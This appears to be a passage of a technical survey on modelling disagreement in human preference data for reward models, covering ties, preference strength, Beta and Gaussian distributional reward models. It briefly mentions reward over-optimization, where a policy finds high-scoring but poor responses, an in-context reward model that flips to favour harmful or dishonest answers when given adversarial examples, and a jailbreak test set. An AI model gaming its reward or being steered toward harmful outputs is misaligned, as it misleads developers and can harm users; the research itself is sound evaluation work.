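These steps raise agreement between judges from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That may well help someone who wants clean training labels, but much of the agreement comes from deleting disagreement, so a model trained on the result will get too few examples of it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar filter to produce 40,476 pairs with an agreement of 0.890, although it does release the pairs that average to zero.

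*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) uses reward models instead of human judges. It collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them all with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a weighted mix of the ten models. Among 1,000 such users, the most popular response won a majority for only about half the prompts. When the researchers instead told a single reward model to judge as 500 different personas, the most popular response won a majority for close to 90% of prompts.

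The split among the mixed users doesn't measure how often people disagree, because it depends on a setting that the researchers choose. Each simulated user also gives the same answer every time, because the answer comes from a weighted sum, so all the disagreement among them is what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent. PersonalLLM is therefore useful for testing whether a method can find stable groups, but not whether it can distinguish them from noise. UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, uses GPT-4 as its judge, so asking the same question twice would measure GPT-4's consistency rather than people's.

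### Why judges disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including pairs that the original HelpSteer2 release had dropped. It counts a pair as diverging if judges favored different responses and at least one judge expressed more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one judge who considered it significantly better. The two datasets aren't directly comparable, because the HelpSteer2 preferences come from subtracting one rating from another.

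To find out why, three of the researchers each read the same 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. They cited length most often, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, when one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. The researchers cited formatting in 20% and 32% of pairs, respectively, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%.

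In about a fifth of pairs in both datasets, the prompt had more than one reasonable meaning. For example, when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response described the server as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a command prompt. Refusals were a major cause of disagreement only in MultiPref, which includes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. In 20% of its diverging pairs, the judges were choosing between two refusals. Factual errors and garbled output played a part in 14% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

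Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes, so developers who train on the majority vote are treating real differences as noise. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the judges. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and with 50 pairs per dataset, a single pair changes a figure by two percentage points. Disagreements about length may also be temporary. A judge with no settled view might pick the long answer about the necklace on Monday and the short one on Thursday, and researchers would find this out only by asking the same question again.

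Knowing the cause of a disagreement still helps in deciding what to do. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language data, sorts causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators. The PostgreSQL prompt is a data problem, and the remedy is a clearer prompt or a chatbot that asks what the user meant. A form without a tie option is a task problem. A lasting difference in how much people like to read lies with the annotators, and personalization can address it.

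### Letting judges call a tie

A tie option makes some disagreement disappear, because judges no longer have to invent a preference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, propose training reward models with an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967. With g as the score gap, it gives

P(A preferred) = σ(g − log θ), P(B preferred) = σ(−g − log θ),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The number θ is at least 1 and sets how readily judges call ties. At θ = 1 there are none, and the model is ordinary Bradley-Terry.

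At θ = 2, two responses with equal scores each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, A wins 57.6% of the time, B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties. If undecided judges have to choose and do so by coin flip, A gets 71.0% of the votes, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0.90 instead of 1. At θ = 5, it learns a gap of only 0.58. Forced choices therefore make preferences look weaker than they are. Liu and colleagues derive a correction for datasets without ties, but report that training with ties works better. However, they lacked suitable human data, so AI models supplied the ties in their experiments.

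This model can't distinguish people agreeing that two responses are equally good from people being divided over which is better. The probability of a tie depends only on the score gap and on θ, which is the same for every pair. Two nearly identical egg recipes and two opposing essays about zoos both have a gap of zero, so the model predicts the same rate of ties for both, although hardly anyone would call the essays a tie. The difference shows up in the tie votes, but a model needs more than a single score per response to use it.

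One argument against offering ties is that they let judges avoid close decisions. Nvidia left the option out for this reason, and to make judges compare responses more carefully. Its results give some support to this choice. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, judges who had to compare them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A tie option might have hidden many of these small preferences.

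A form can record both ties and forced choices by asking two questions. Liu and colleagues describe a procedure for their theory in which judges may call a tie but must then say which response they would pick anyway. The second question adds one click for each tied pair, and a developer who stores both answers can train with or without ties.

### How many people and how strongly

Vote shares don't measure how strongly people feel. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two corrections, one to an obvious spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley-Terry assigns both corrections about the same score gap, although the second matters far more. In the Pell Grant example, by contrast, there were few votes, but the students who cast them had a great deal at stake. Votes also don't fix a unit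 for strength of feeling, which is a problem for Gaussian models too.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. One answer came to 6.34 for replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures, and another came to 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the nuclear family. The researchers collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The labelers estimated that naming a price took 6–10% longer than just choosing a response.

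A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The comparison favors the price-trained model, because it was trained on the task being tested, but it shows that the prices aren't pure noise. The prices were hypothetical, since nobody paid them. The researchers also divide each labeler's prices by their spread to make people with different budgets comparable, which removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

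Strength ratings are easier to collect because most forms already include them, but people use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's annotators mostly chose "better", while another vendor's annotators mostly chose ratings near the middle. The vendors may have trained their staff differently, or the prompts may have differed in difficulty. Either way, a 2 from one group may mean the same as a 1 from the other.

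In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask which of two preferences is stronger instead of asking for a rating on a scale. If a judge prefers A to B and C to D, and says the first preference is stronger, training pushes the gap between A and B above the gap between C and D. In one test, language models trained this way beat a model trained on plain choices 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for models that used numerical strength scores. But GPT-4.1-mini supplied the judgments and a reward model picked the winners. The study did not test how well people can make these comparisons, which require keeping two prompts and four responses in mind.

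The labeling form can record response times automatically. People tend to decide faster when they feel strongly, but some people also read faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks comparisons by response time only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one judge, and trains the model to give quicker decisions larger score gaps. In simulations, this method needed 61–83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

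For their language experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues instead used agreement between judges as the sign of preference strength. This may help a model learn, but it again confuses the share of judges who prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it. Everyone agrees about the spelling mistake, for example, so it would count as a strong preference even if they care little about it.

Training on strength ratings can cause the same confusion. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) multiplies the loss for each comparison by its strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 91.5% to 92.7%. But suppose six judges find A slightly better and four find B much better, and a developer trains on each vote separately. A then has a total weight of 6 and B has 12, so the best score gap is log(6/12), or −0.69.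 With equal weights, it would be log(6/4), or 0.41. Favoring B may be right if the four care that much more, but the gap no longer gives the share of judges who prefer A. Converting it to a probability gives 33%, when the actual share is 60%. Storing votes and strengths in separate columns keeps both available.

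## Putting a Beta distribution on the preference probability

Votes of 6–4 and 600–400 produce the same Bradley-Terry score gap, but a Beta distribution can tell them apart. It is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, so it can express how plausible each possible value of a preference probability is. Two positive parameters, a and b, set its shape. Its density at a value z is proportional to

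z^(a−1) · (1 − z)^(b−1).

The mean is m = a/(a + b). The concentration is c = a + b, and the distribution narrows as c grows. The standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(c + 1)).

Updating a Beta(a, b) distribution only requires counting votes. If z is the probability that a judge picks response A, each vote for A multiplies the density by z, which adds 1 to a, and each vote for B multiplies it by 1 − z, which adds 1 to b. A common choice for the starting distribution, called the prior, is Beta(1,1), the uniform distribution, which makes all values of z equally plausible.

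| Votes (A–B) | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1–0 | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 6–4 | Beta(7,5) | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 600–400 | Beta(601,401) | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| 3,000–0 | Beta(3001,1) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

After ten votes split 6–4, there is still a 27% chance that most people prefer B, but after a thousand votes in the same proportion, that chance is practically zero. Unanimous votes no longer imply certainty, since a single vote for A moves the mean only to 67%.

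The prior matters most when votes are scarce. A developer who expects most pairs to be close might start from Beta(10,10). The 6–4 vote then gives a mean of 0.53 instead of 0.58, while the 600–400 vote still gives 0.60.

### Uncertainty about a share and differences between people

The width of a Beta distribution can mean two things. In the table, it describes uncertainty about a single number, the share of the population that prefers A. This uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as more votes come in.

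A Beta distribution can also describe how the probability of picking A varies across people in a population. This spread reflects persistent disagreement, so collecting more votes doesn't reduce it.

If most readers feel strongly for or against zoos, their personal probabilities of preferring the pro-zoo essay to the anti-zoo essay might follow Beta(0.1,0.1), a U-shaped distribution in which about three-quarters of people pick their favored essay at least 95% of the time. For the two egg recipes that differ by a comma, the personal probabilities might follow Beta(50,50), with nearly everyone close to 50%. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5.

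Counting anonymous votes from a uniform prior can never produce the U shape, which requires both parameters to be below 1. The uniform prior starts them at 1, and counting only adds to them. A 500–500 vote on the zoo essays gives Beta(501,501), which is a correct estimate that the population is split almost exactly in half. But someone who read it as the spread of preferences across people would conclude that almost every reader is indifferent, when most have firm views.

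Under the second kind of Beta distribution, which describes personal probabilities, the measure of persistent disagreement from Saravanan and colleagues equals 4m(1 − m)/(c + 1). The measure runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0.83 for the zoo essays and 0.01 for the recipes. A reader asked twice would change their answer 8% of the time for the essays and almost half the time for the recipes.

### What one vote per pair can teach

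Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, which is not enough to learn the concentration. If a model outputs Beta(a,b) for a pair, the predicted chance that a judge votes for A is the distribution's mean, a/(a + b). Beta(0.1,0.1), Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) all predict 50%, so a single vote is equally likely under all three.

The concentration of the Beta distribution is not identifiable from pairs with one vote each, however many pairs there are. The likelihood of the dataset is a product of one term per pair, and each term depends only on the mean of that pair's Beta distribution. A model trained by maximum likelihood on such data learns the same thing as a Bradley-Terry model.

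Two votes per pair, from different judges, would give some information about the concentration. Suppose response A wins 60% of the votes across a large group of pairs that a network can't distinguish. If A's true share is 60% in every pair, two judges of the same pair agree 52% of the time. If the share is 20% in half the pairs and 100% in the other half, they agree 84% of the time. One vote per pair wouldn't separate these cases, because A wins 60% of the votes in both. The second case calls for a wider distribution because the true share varies from pair to pair.

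A different training loss can't get around this. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the losses proposed for such models don't reward them for accurately reporting uncertainty due to limited data. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs et al., 2023) argued that no meaningful loss can do so if it compares the predicted distribution with single observed labels.

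Suppose one forecaster's belief about z is Beta(1,1) and another's is Beta(50,50). Both think the next vote is equally likely to go either way, so any report scored on that vote has the same expected loss for both. A loss that made Beta(1,1) the uniquely best report for the first forecaster would also make it the best report for the second, who would have to understate their confidence.

### A reward model with a confidence output

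In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) nevertheless train a reward model on single labels to output a Beta distribution. Their variational in-context reward model takes as input a prompt, a response and a set of example comparisons that show what kind of response to favor. If the examples consistently favor short answers, the model should prefer the one-word answer about Paris. An ordinary reward model would need retraining to change its preferences this way.

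The model produces two numbers for each response, a utility u and a confidence score s. For a pair of responses, they determine the mean and concentration of a Beta distribution:

m = σ(u(A) − u(B)), c = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1,

where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s) turns any number into a positive one. The parameters are then a = mc and b = (1 − m)c. With a utility gap of 1 and confidence scores of 2 and 3, the mean is 0.73 and the concentration is 6.2, which gives roughly Beta(4.5,1.7). The mean is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, so the only addition is the concentration.

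Because each response adds the same amount to the concentration whatever it is compared with, the model can't represent some patterns of disagreement. Suppose two essays argue for zoos and two argue against. People may disagree strongly when comparing essays from opposite sides but barely care which of two essays on the same side they get. To represent this as a spread across people, the model would need a low concentration for opposing essays and a high one for essays on the same side. But the average concentration must be the same whether the four essays are split into two same-side pairs or two opposing pairs.

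When the judge picked A, the training loss is

−E[log z] + λ · KL(Beta(a,b) ‖ Beta(1,1)),

where E is the average over the predicted distribution. For a Beta distribution, E[log z] equals ψ(a) − ψ(a + b), where ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. This part of the loss is smallest when the distribution sits close to 1. The second part is a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform prior, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0.1, three possible outputs compare as follows.

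| Output | −E[log z] | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Beta(11,1) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Beta(101,1) | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Hong and colleagues prove that the best output for a fixed pair with this label is Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1). With λ = 0.1, that is Beta(11, 1), which has a mean of about 0.92 and a concentration of 12. The utility gap therefore stops at log 11, or about 2.4, whereas it would grow indefinitely without the penalty.

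The value of λ determines how many votes a single label counts as. At λ = 1, the optimum is Beta(2,1), the correct posterior after one vote. At λ = 0.1, the optimum is the posterior after ten unanimous votes.

In the full method, Hong and colleagues divide λ by the number of examples, so the penalty also weakens as that number grows. With 16 examples, the most they used in training, the optimum becomes Beta(161,1), as if 160 judges had agreed. The idea is that more examples give more evidence about what the user wants. But the formula for the concentration contains only the number of examples, so 16 examples that contradict each other produce the same target as 16 that agree.

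### Where the concentration comes from

The same calculation can be extended to pairs on which judges disagree. Suppose a share p of the labels favor A. These may be several votes on one pair, or single votes on many pairs that the network can't tell apart. The average loss is then

−p · E[log z] − (1 − p) · E[log(1 − z)] + λ · KL(Beta(a,b) ‖ Beta(1,1)).

The uniform density equals 1 everywhere, so the divergence is just E[log f(z)], where f is the density of Beta(a,b). Collecting the terms gives

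λ · E[log f(z) − log(z^(p/λ) · (1 − z)^((1−p)/λ))].

The expression inside the second logarithm is, up to a constant factor, the density of Beta(1 + p/λ, 1 + (1 − p)/λ). The average loss is therefore λ times the divergence of the output from that distribution, plus a constant. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so this Beta distribution is the best possible output.

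The two parameters add up to a concentration of 2 + 1/λ, which doesn't depend on the share p. With λ = 0.1, the concentration is 12 for every pair. A unanimous pair gets Beta(11,1) and an evenly split one gets Beta(6,6). A pair on which 60% prefer A gets Beta(7,5), which is the right distribution after ten votes, but the model would output the same one after a thousand.

This can be hard to notice because the width still varies plausibly. Beta(11,1) has a standard deviation of 0.08 and Beta(6,6) has 0.14, so clear pairs look more certain than contested ones. But the parameters sum to 12 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mean, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model already provides.

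The problem also affects evidential deep learning, a wider family of methods in which one network outputs a distribution over probabilities. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved this result for any number of categories and any starting parameters. When they trained such models on increasing amounts of real data, accuracy improved but the reported uncertainty due to limited data stayed almost constant. They conclude that this uncertainty must come from variation between models trained on the same task, for example on different random samples of the data. A single network can then learn to reproduce that variation.

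The concentration may still be useful for comparing inputs. The formula describes a network that can choose the best output for each pair separately. A real network shares its weights across pairs, so it may produce unusual values on unfamiliar text. Shen and colleagues found that evidential models can be good at detecting images unlike their training data, although the amount of uncertainty they report has no statistical meaning. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) similarly describes the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" and concludes that only relative comparisons make sense. A response pair with a concentration of 4 might then be less like the training data than one with a concentration of 12, but the 12 would not mean twelve votes' worth of evidence.

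It is unknown whether this holds for preference data. Hong and colleagues plot the average mean and concentration during training, and both end up higher when λ is smaller, as the formula predicts. They don't compare the concentration with the number of human votes on a pair or with how much the voters disagree. This comparison would be easy to run on a dataset like MultiPref, which keeps the individual votes.

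### What the examples and the penalty achieve

The experiments mainly test how well the model adapts to examples. Hong and colleagues trained it from small language models on Skywork-Preferences, a public preference dataset, and evaluated it on RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, code and math. Average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A static Bradley-Terry model reached 70.2% without examples. The 0.6-point difference is smaller than the adaptive model's standard deviation of 1.0 points across four random draws, so the two models perform about equally well when the adaptive model has 64 examples.

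The new model's adaptability is its more convincing advantage. When Hong and colleagues added 64 examples to the static model's input without retraining it, its accuracy fell to 67.8%. But when the examples favored harmful or dishonest responses, the new model reversed its preferences to match them on up to 89% of test pairs. They therefore recommend controlling who can supply the examples.

They also tested whether the model responds proportionally to mixed examples. They reversed a fraction of the example labels, from none to all in steps of 10%, and measured how often the model took the reversed side on new pairs. For example, if 30% of the examples favored the more harmful response, the model should favor it on 30% of the new pairs. The error is the average absolute difference between the two percentages. The results with 32 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF were as follows:

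| Training method | Error |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with examples | 0.26 |
| Beta output, no penalty | 0.25 |
| Beta output, constant penalty | 0.14 |
| Beta output, penalty divided by number of examples | 0.10 |

In the comparison, the penalty mattered far more than the Beta output. Adding the output alone barely changed the error, and with four examples it raised the error slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28. The penalty may help only because it keeps the means away from 0 and 1, which other limits on the scores would also do. Hong and colleagues did not test a Bradley-Terry model with a comparable penalty on its score gaps.

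The paper calls this measure a calibration error, but it depends only on which response the model favors. It therefore ignores the concentration and reveals little about whether the predicted probabilities are right. It can even be high for an accurate model. For example, when 30% of the examples are reversed, a model that read them perfectly would give every new pair a 30% chance of going the reversed way. It would then favor the reversed side 0% of the time, for an error of 0.30. Averaged over all the mixtures, its error would be about 0.18, worse than the 0.10 in the table.

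In a separate experiment, the researchers used the model to train a small language model on math problems. They gave the reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to other problems as examples. The reward for a single response was softplus(s) · u, the utility multiplied by the confidence. The trained language model solved 53.8% of the 500 problems in MATH500, compared with 51.4% after training with a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% after training with a program that checked the final answers.

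This is weak evidence for the confidence output. The lead over Bradley-Terry is 12 problems, which chance could easily produce, and a version with λ = 0.5 scored only 50.2%. The researchers didn't test the utility alone, so the experiment can't show whether multiplying it by the confidence helped.

The multiplication itself, which Hong and colleagues call a heuristic, also has a problem. Adding a constant to all the utilities leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but can change the order of the rewards. Suppose A has a utility of 1 and a confidence factor of 2, while B has a utility of 0.5 and a confidence factor of 5. B gets the higher reward, 2.5 against 2. Subtracting 1 from both utilities gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of −2.5, so A now ranks higher.

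Hong and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the best-fitting scores on the training pairs are finite. They also say it guarantees protection against over-optimization, which means raising a reward model's score while the quality people care about stalls or falls. But even when the best-fitting scores are finite, a policy can find responses unlike any in the training data that get high scores without being good.

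### Counting wins in robot control

Vote counts can carry information about confidence when the same item appears in many comparisons. This happens more often in robotics, where judges compare recordings of a robot's movements, called trajectories, and the same stretch of movement may appear repeatedly. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a Beta distribution to give lower scores to behavior that judges have rarely compared.

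The Beta distribution here describes the chance that a trajectory would beat an average one, rather than a particular opponent. This chance is e^r/(e^r + 1) if the scores r are centered on zero. In the simplest version, a and b start at 1, each win adds 1 to a, and each loss adds 1 to b. A trajectory with three wins and no losses has Beta(4,1), and one with 30 wins and 10 losses has Beta(31,11). The first has the higher mean, 0.80 against 0.74, but its estimate is far less certain.

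Xu and colleagues use this distribution as the prior when they fit the scores. This has the same effect as adding a wins and b losses against an average opponent to each trajectory's record. This method keeps the scores finite but counts the same comparisons twice, first in the prior and then in the fit. Suppose the trajectory with three wins faced only average opponents. Starting from a uniform prior, counting its wins once gives it an 80% chance of beating an average trajectory, while counting them twice gives 87.5%.

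For continuous movements, where exact repeats are rare, a neural network predicts a and b instead. The training objective printed in the paper doesn't quite reproduce vote counting. Each lost comparison should add the logarithm of 1 minus the probability of winning, but the formula subtracts the logarithm of the probability of winning. Equal numbers of wins and losses therefore cancel, and the best output for a trajectory with a 50–50 record is the uniform prior, the same as for a trajectory that nobody has compared.

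A second network turns the scores into a reward distribution. It predicts a mean and standard deviation for the reward at each step, draws several samples, and moves each sample toward the best-fitting score over a fixed number of iterations. The remaining spread among the samples is meant to reflect uncertainty. But Xu and colleagues prove that the iterations lead to the best fit from any starting point, so the spread would disappear with enough iterations, and its size depends partly on how many are run.

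In a simple grid world, the width nevertheless behaved as intended. A robot could take a long safe route or a shorter one through an area where its moves sometimes went wrong. These errors made trajectories on the short route more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons. The model gave the error-prone area higher average rewards but much larger standard deviations, about 0.08 per step compared with 0.003 or less on the safe route. When the researchers raised the share of judgments favoring the short route from 60% to 70% and 80%, the difference in average reward grew, but the difference in width stayed about the same. This suggests that the width reflected how scarce the data was, not how evenly the judgments split.

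The robot's policy then maximizes its average reward in the worst 10% of cases, which makes it avoid areas with uncertain rewards. In three mazes, the robot averaged between 5 and 86 steps per run in the risky areas, compared with 71 to 273 under ordinary preference learning. The two methods differ in several ways, however. Experiments with two simulated robots, an ant and a swimmer, test the effect of the learned prior more directly because the researchers also ran the method with a uniform prior in its place.

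| Robot and prior | Steps in risky area | Average reward | Average reward in worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, uniform | 44.4 | −2,061 | −2,577 |
| Ant, learned | 21.8 | −1,896 | −2,215 |
| Swimmer, uniform | 252.4 | −2,711 | −3,856 |
| Swimmer, learned | 113.6 | −2,913 | −3,498 |

The learned prior roughly halved the time in the risky area and improved the worst runs for both robots, although the swimmer's average reward fell. These preferences came from a program, but Xu and colleagues also used human judgments in four simulated running and walking tasks, with random penalties for going too fast or leaning too far. Their method had the best results in the worst 10% of runs on all four tasks. It also had the highest average reward on three and nearly tied for first on the fourth.

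They then applied the method to language models, using 10,000 safety comparisons. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers to 280 prompts with those of the original models. For an eight-billion-parameter model, answers from this method won 65.7% of the time, compared with 59.3% for ordinary RLHF and 62.9% for the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. The lead over the distributional method amounts to about eight prompts and could easily be due to chance.

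The method works in these experiments because the rare behavior is also dangerous. In the mazes, the rare trajectories come from the risky area. For the language models, the researchers deliberately chose data in which safe responses outnumbered harmful ones. In another dataset, the rare responses might be unusually good, such as a correct but unfamiliar proof, and the same caution would penalize them.

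Counting would also work poorly in an ordinary chatbot dataset, where most responses appear only once. Each of these responses would get Beta(2,1) if it won and Beta(1,2) if it lost, so all their distributions would be equally concentrated.

### Beta distributions for careless judges

A Beta distribution can describe the judges instead of the responses. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study the votes that chatbots collect by occasionally showing a user two answers and asking which is better. Users know what they wanted from their questions, but nobody pays them to read both answers carefully. Cai and Li therefore give each user an attentiveness score η, which ranges from 0 for a user who picks at random to 1 for a user who judges properly.

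To measure attentiveness without checking individual answers, the researchers generate the two responses with different language models, one usually better than the other. If careful judges prefer the stronger model's answer a share w of the time, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

1/2 + η · (w − 1/2).

If w is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 90% of the time, and a user who picks it in 35 of 50 comparisons has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5.

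The Beta distribution describes how attentiveness varies across users. An expectation-maximization algorithm fits it by alternately estimating each user's likely attentiveness from the current distribution and that user's votes, and adjusting the distribution to fit those estimates. The distribution's spread reflects differences between users, so recruiting more of them doesn't narrow it. This spread can be learned because each user votes many times, whereas the concentration can't be learned from a dataset with one vote per pair.

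The votes alone don't determine both a user's attentiveness and the stronger model's true win rate. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when that model's true win rate is 60%, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 when the win rate is 100%. Cai and Li therefore assume that the win rate is known, and suggest that engineers or language experts estimate it from a few dozen comparisons.

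A test of the method simulated 400 users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive judgments, and coin flips supplied the rest. The filter kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and a language model was trained on their votes with direct preference optimization. When users' attentiveness followed a Beta(6,2) distribution (mean 0.75), filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 58% to 64% on prompts from UltraFeedback, but only from 67% to 68% on prompts from HelpSteer3. When both responses came from the same model, filtering had no effect on the win rate, because attentive and careless users then pick each side equally often.

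Among real users, low estimated attentiveness may reflect unusual taste rather than carelessness, as low reliability may among MultiPref's judges. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a careful user who likes brevity may pick it only half the time and get an estimate near 0. The simulation couldn't show this problem because all its attentive judgments came from the same reward model.

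## Giving each response a mean and a variance

A Beta distribution over the preference probability describes a pair of responses. Another approach gives each response its own distribution and computes the preference probability from the two responses' distributions, as Thurstone did for handwriting samples. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this for language models, under the name distributional preference learning, in the paper that contains the Borda-count theorem. The spread of a response's distribution should show how much its value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging or which instructions they were following. This spread would remain even with unlimited labels.

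### Two outputs instead of one

In the mean-and-variance version, the network has two outputs for each response. The first is the mean, μ. The softplus function turns the second into a positive standard deviation, s. When a judge picks A over B, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

which is the negative logarithm of Thurstone's formula. Another name for the normal distribution is the Gaussian, so models of this type are Gaussian reward models.

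With one vote per pair, no amount of data determines the concentration of a Beta distribution, but the votes do give some information about the standard deviation s, because s changes the predicted win rates. Suppose response A has a mean of 0 and faces a weak opponent with a mean of −2 and a strong one with a mean of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If A's standard deviation is also 1, it beats the weak opponent 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, it beats them 74% and 26% of the time. The wider a response's distribution, the less its chance of winning depends on its opponent.

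This only works if the opponents differ in quality, because two responses with equal means each win half the time, whatever their spreads. The network also has to estimate most responses' spreads from the results of similar responses, as it does their means.

The categorical version replaces the bell curve with ten values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the network gives each value a probability. The predicted chance that A wins is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's, with ties counting half. A categorical distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent an essay that half the readers love and half hate, while a bell curve would have its single peak at a middling score that no reader would give.

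Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the distributions to measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. Their measure, r², is the explained variance:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

If the responses' means have a variance of 3 and their individual variances average 1, r² is 0.75. Under the model, a quarter of the variation in value then comes from hidden context and the rest from differences between responses.

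### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has a known kind of hidden context. Half of its comparisons record which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was more harmless. These objectives often conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. A model trained on the pooled data isn't given the objective behind each label.

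At first, however, the models could infer the objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the original human, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. The final dataset thus contains considerable ordinary noise as well as the conflict that the researchers introduced.

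They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on each half separately and on both together.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance (r²) fell for both versions when the labels mixed two objectives. But a developer who computes r² once, on one dataset, would not know whether the result is low, because the mean-and-variance model scored 0.53 on the conflicting data and the categorical model scored the same on the harmlessness data alone. The categorical model was trained with a small bonus for spreading probability over the ten values, which widens the distributions and probably accounts for some of the difference between the models.

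The second test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The researchers took 187 prompts from a collection by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. Each prompt had produced a safe response from one chatbot and a harmful response from another. The researchers measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful response, and how often it agreed with human judges about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

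| Model and training data | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, both, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, both, by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

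The 0.01 quantile is the value that a draw from the distribution has a 1% chance of falling below. For a normal distribution, it is μ − 2.33s. One of the prompts asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose the article gets a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, because it is helpful but harmful, and a refusal gets a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The article has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is −0.83, which is lower than the refusal's −0.16.

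All of the benefit came from using the quantile. When the researchers compared responses by their means, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model, which did so on 47 prompts. Switching to the quantile cut the categorical model's count from 60 to 25, too far below 47 to put down to chance. The mean-and-variance model's count fell to 38, but that is nine fewer than the standard model's, which could be chance.

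Helpfulness was about two percentage points lower than with the standard model. A developer who knows which objective each label followed could train two separate models and choose how to combine them. The distributional approach is for cases where nobody recorded the objective, for example because some judges read the instructions differently. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the quantile scores to see whether it resisted jailbreaks.

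### A standard deviation without a unit

Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both standard deviations are 1. The predicted chance that A wins is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If we double the means and standard deviations, the chance is Φ(2/√8), which is still 0.76. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number c leaves the prediction unchanged, because c cancels from the numerator and denominator.

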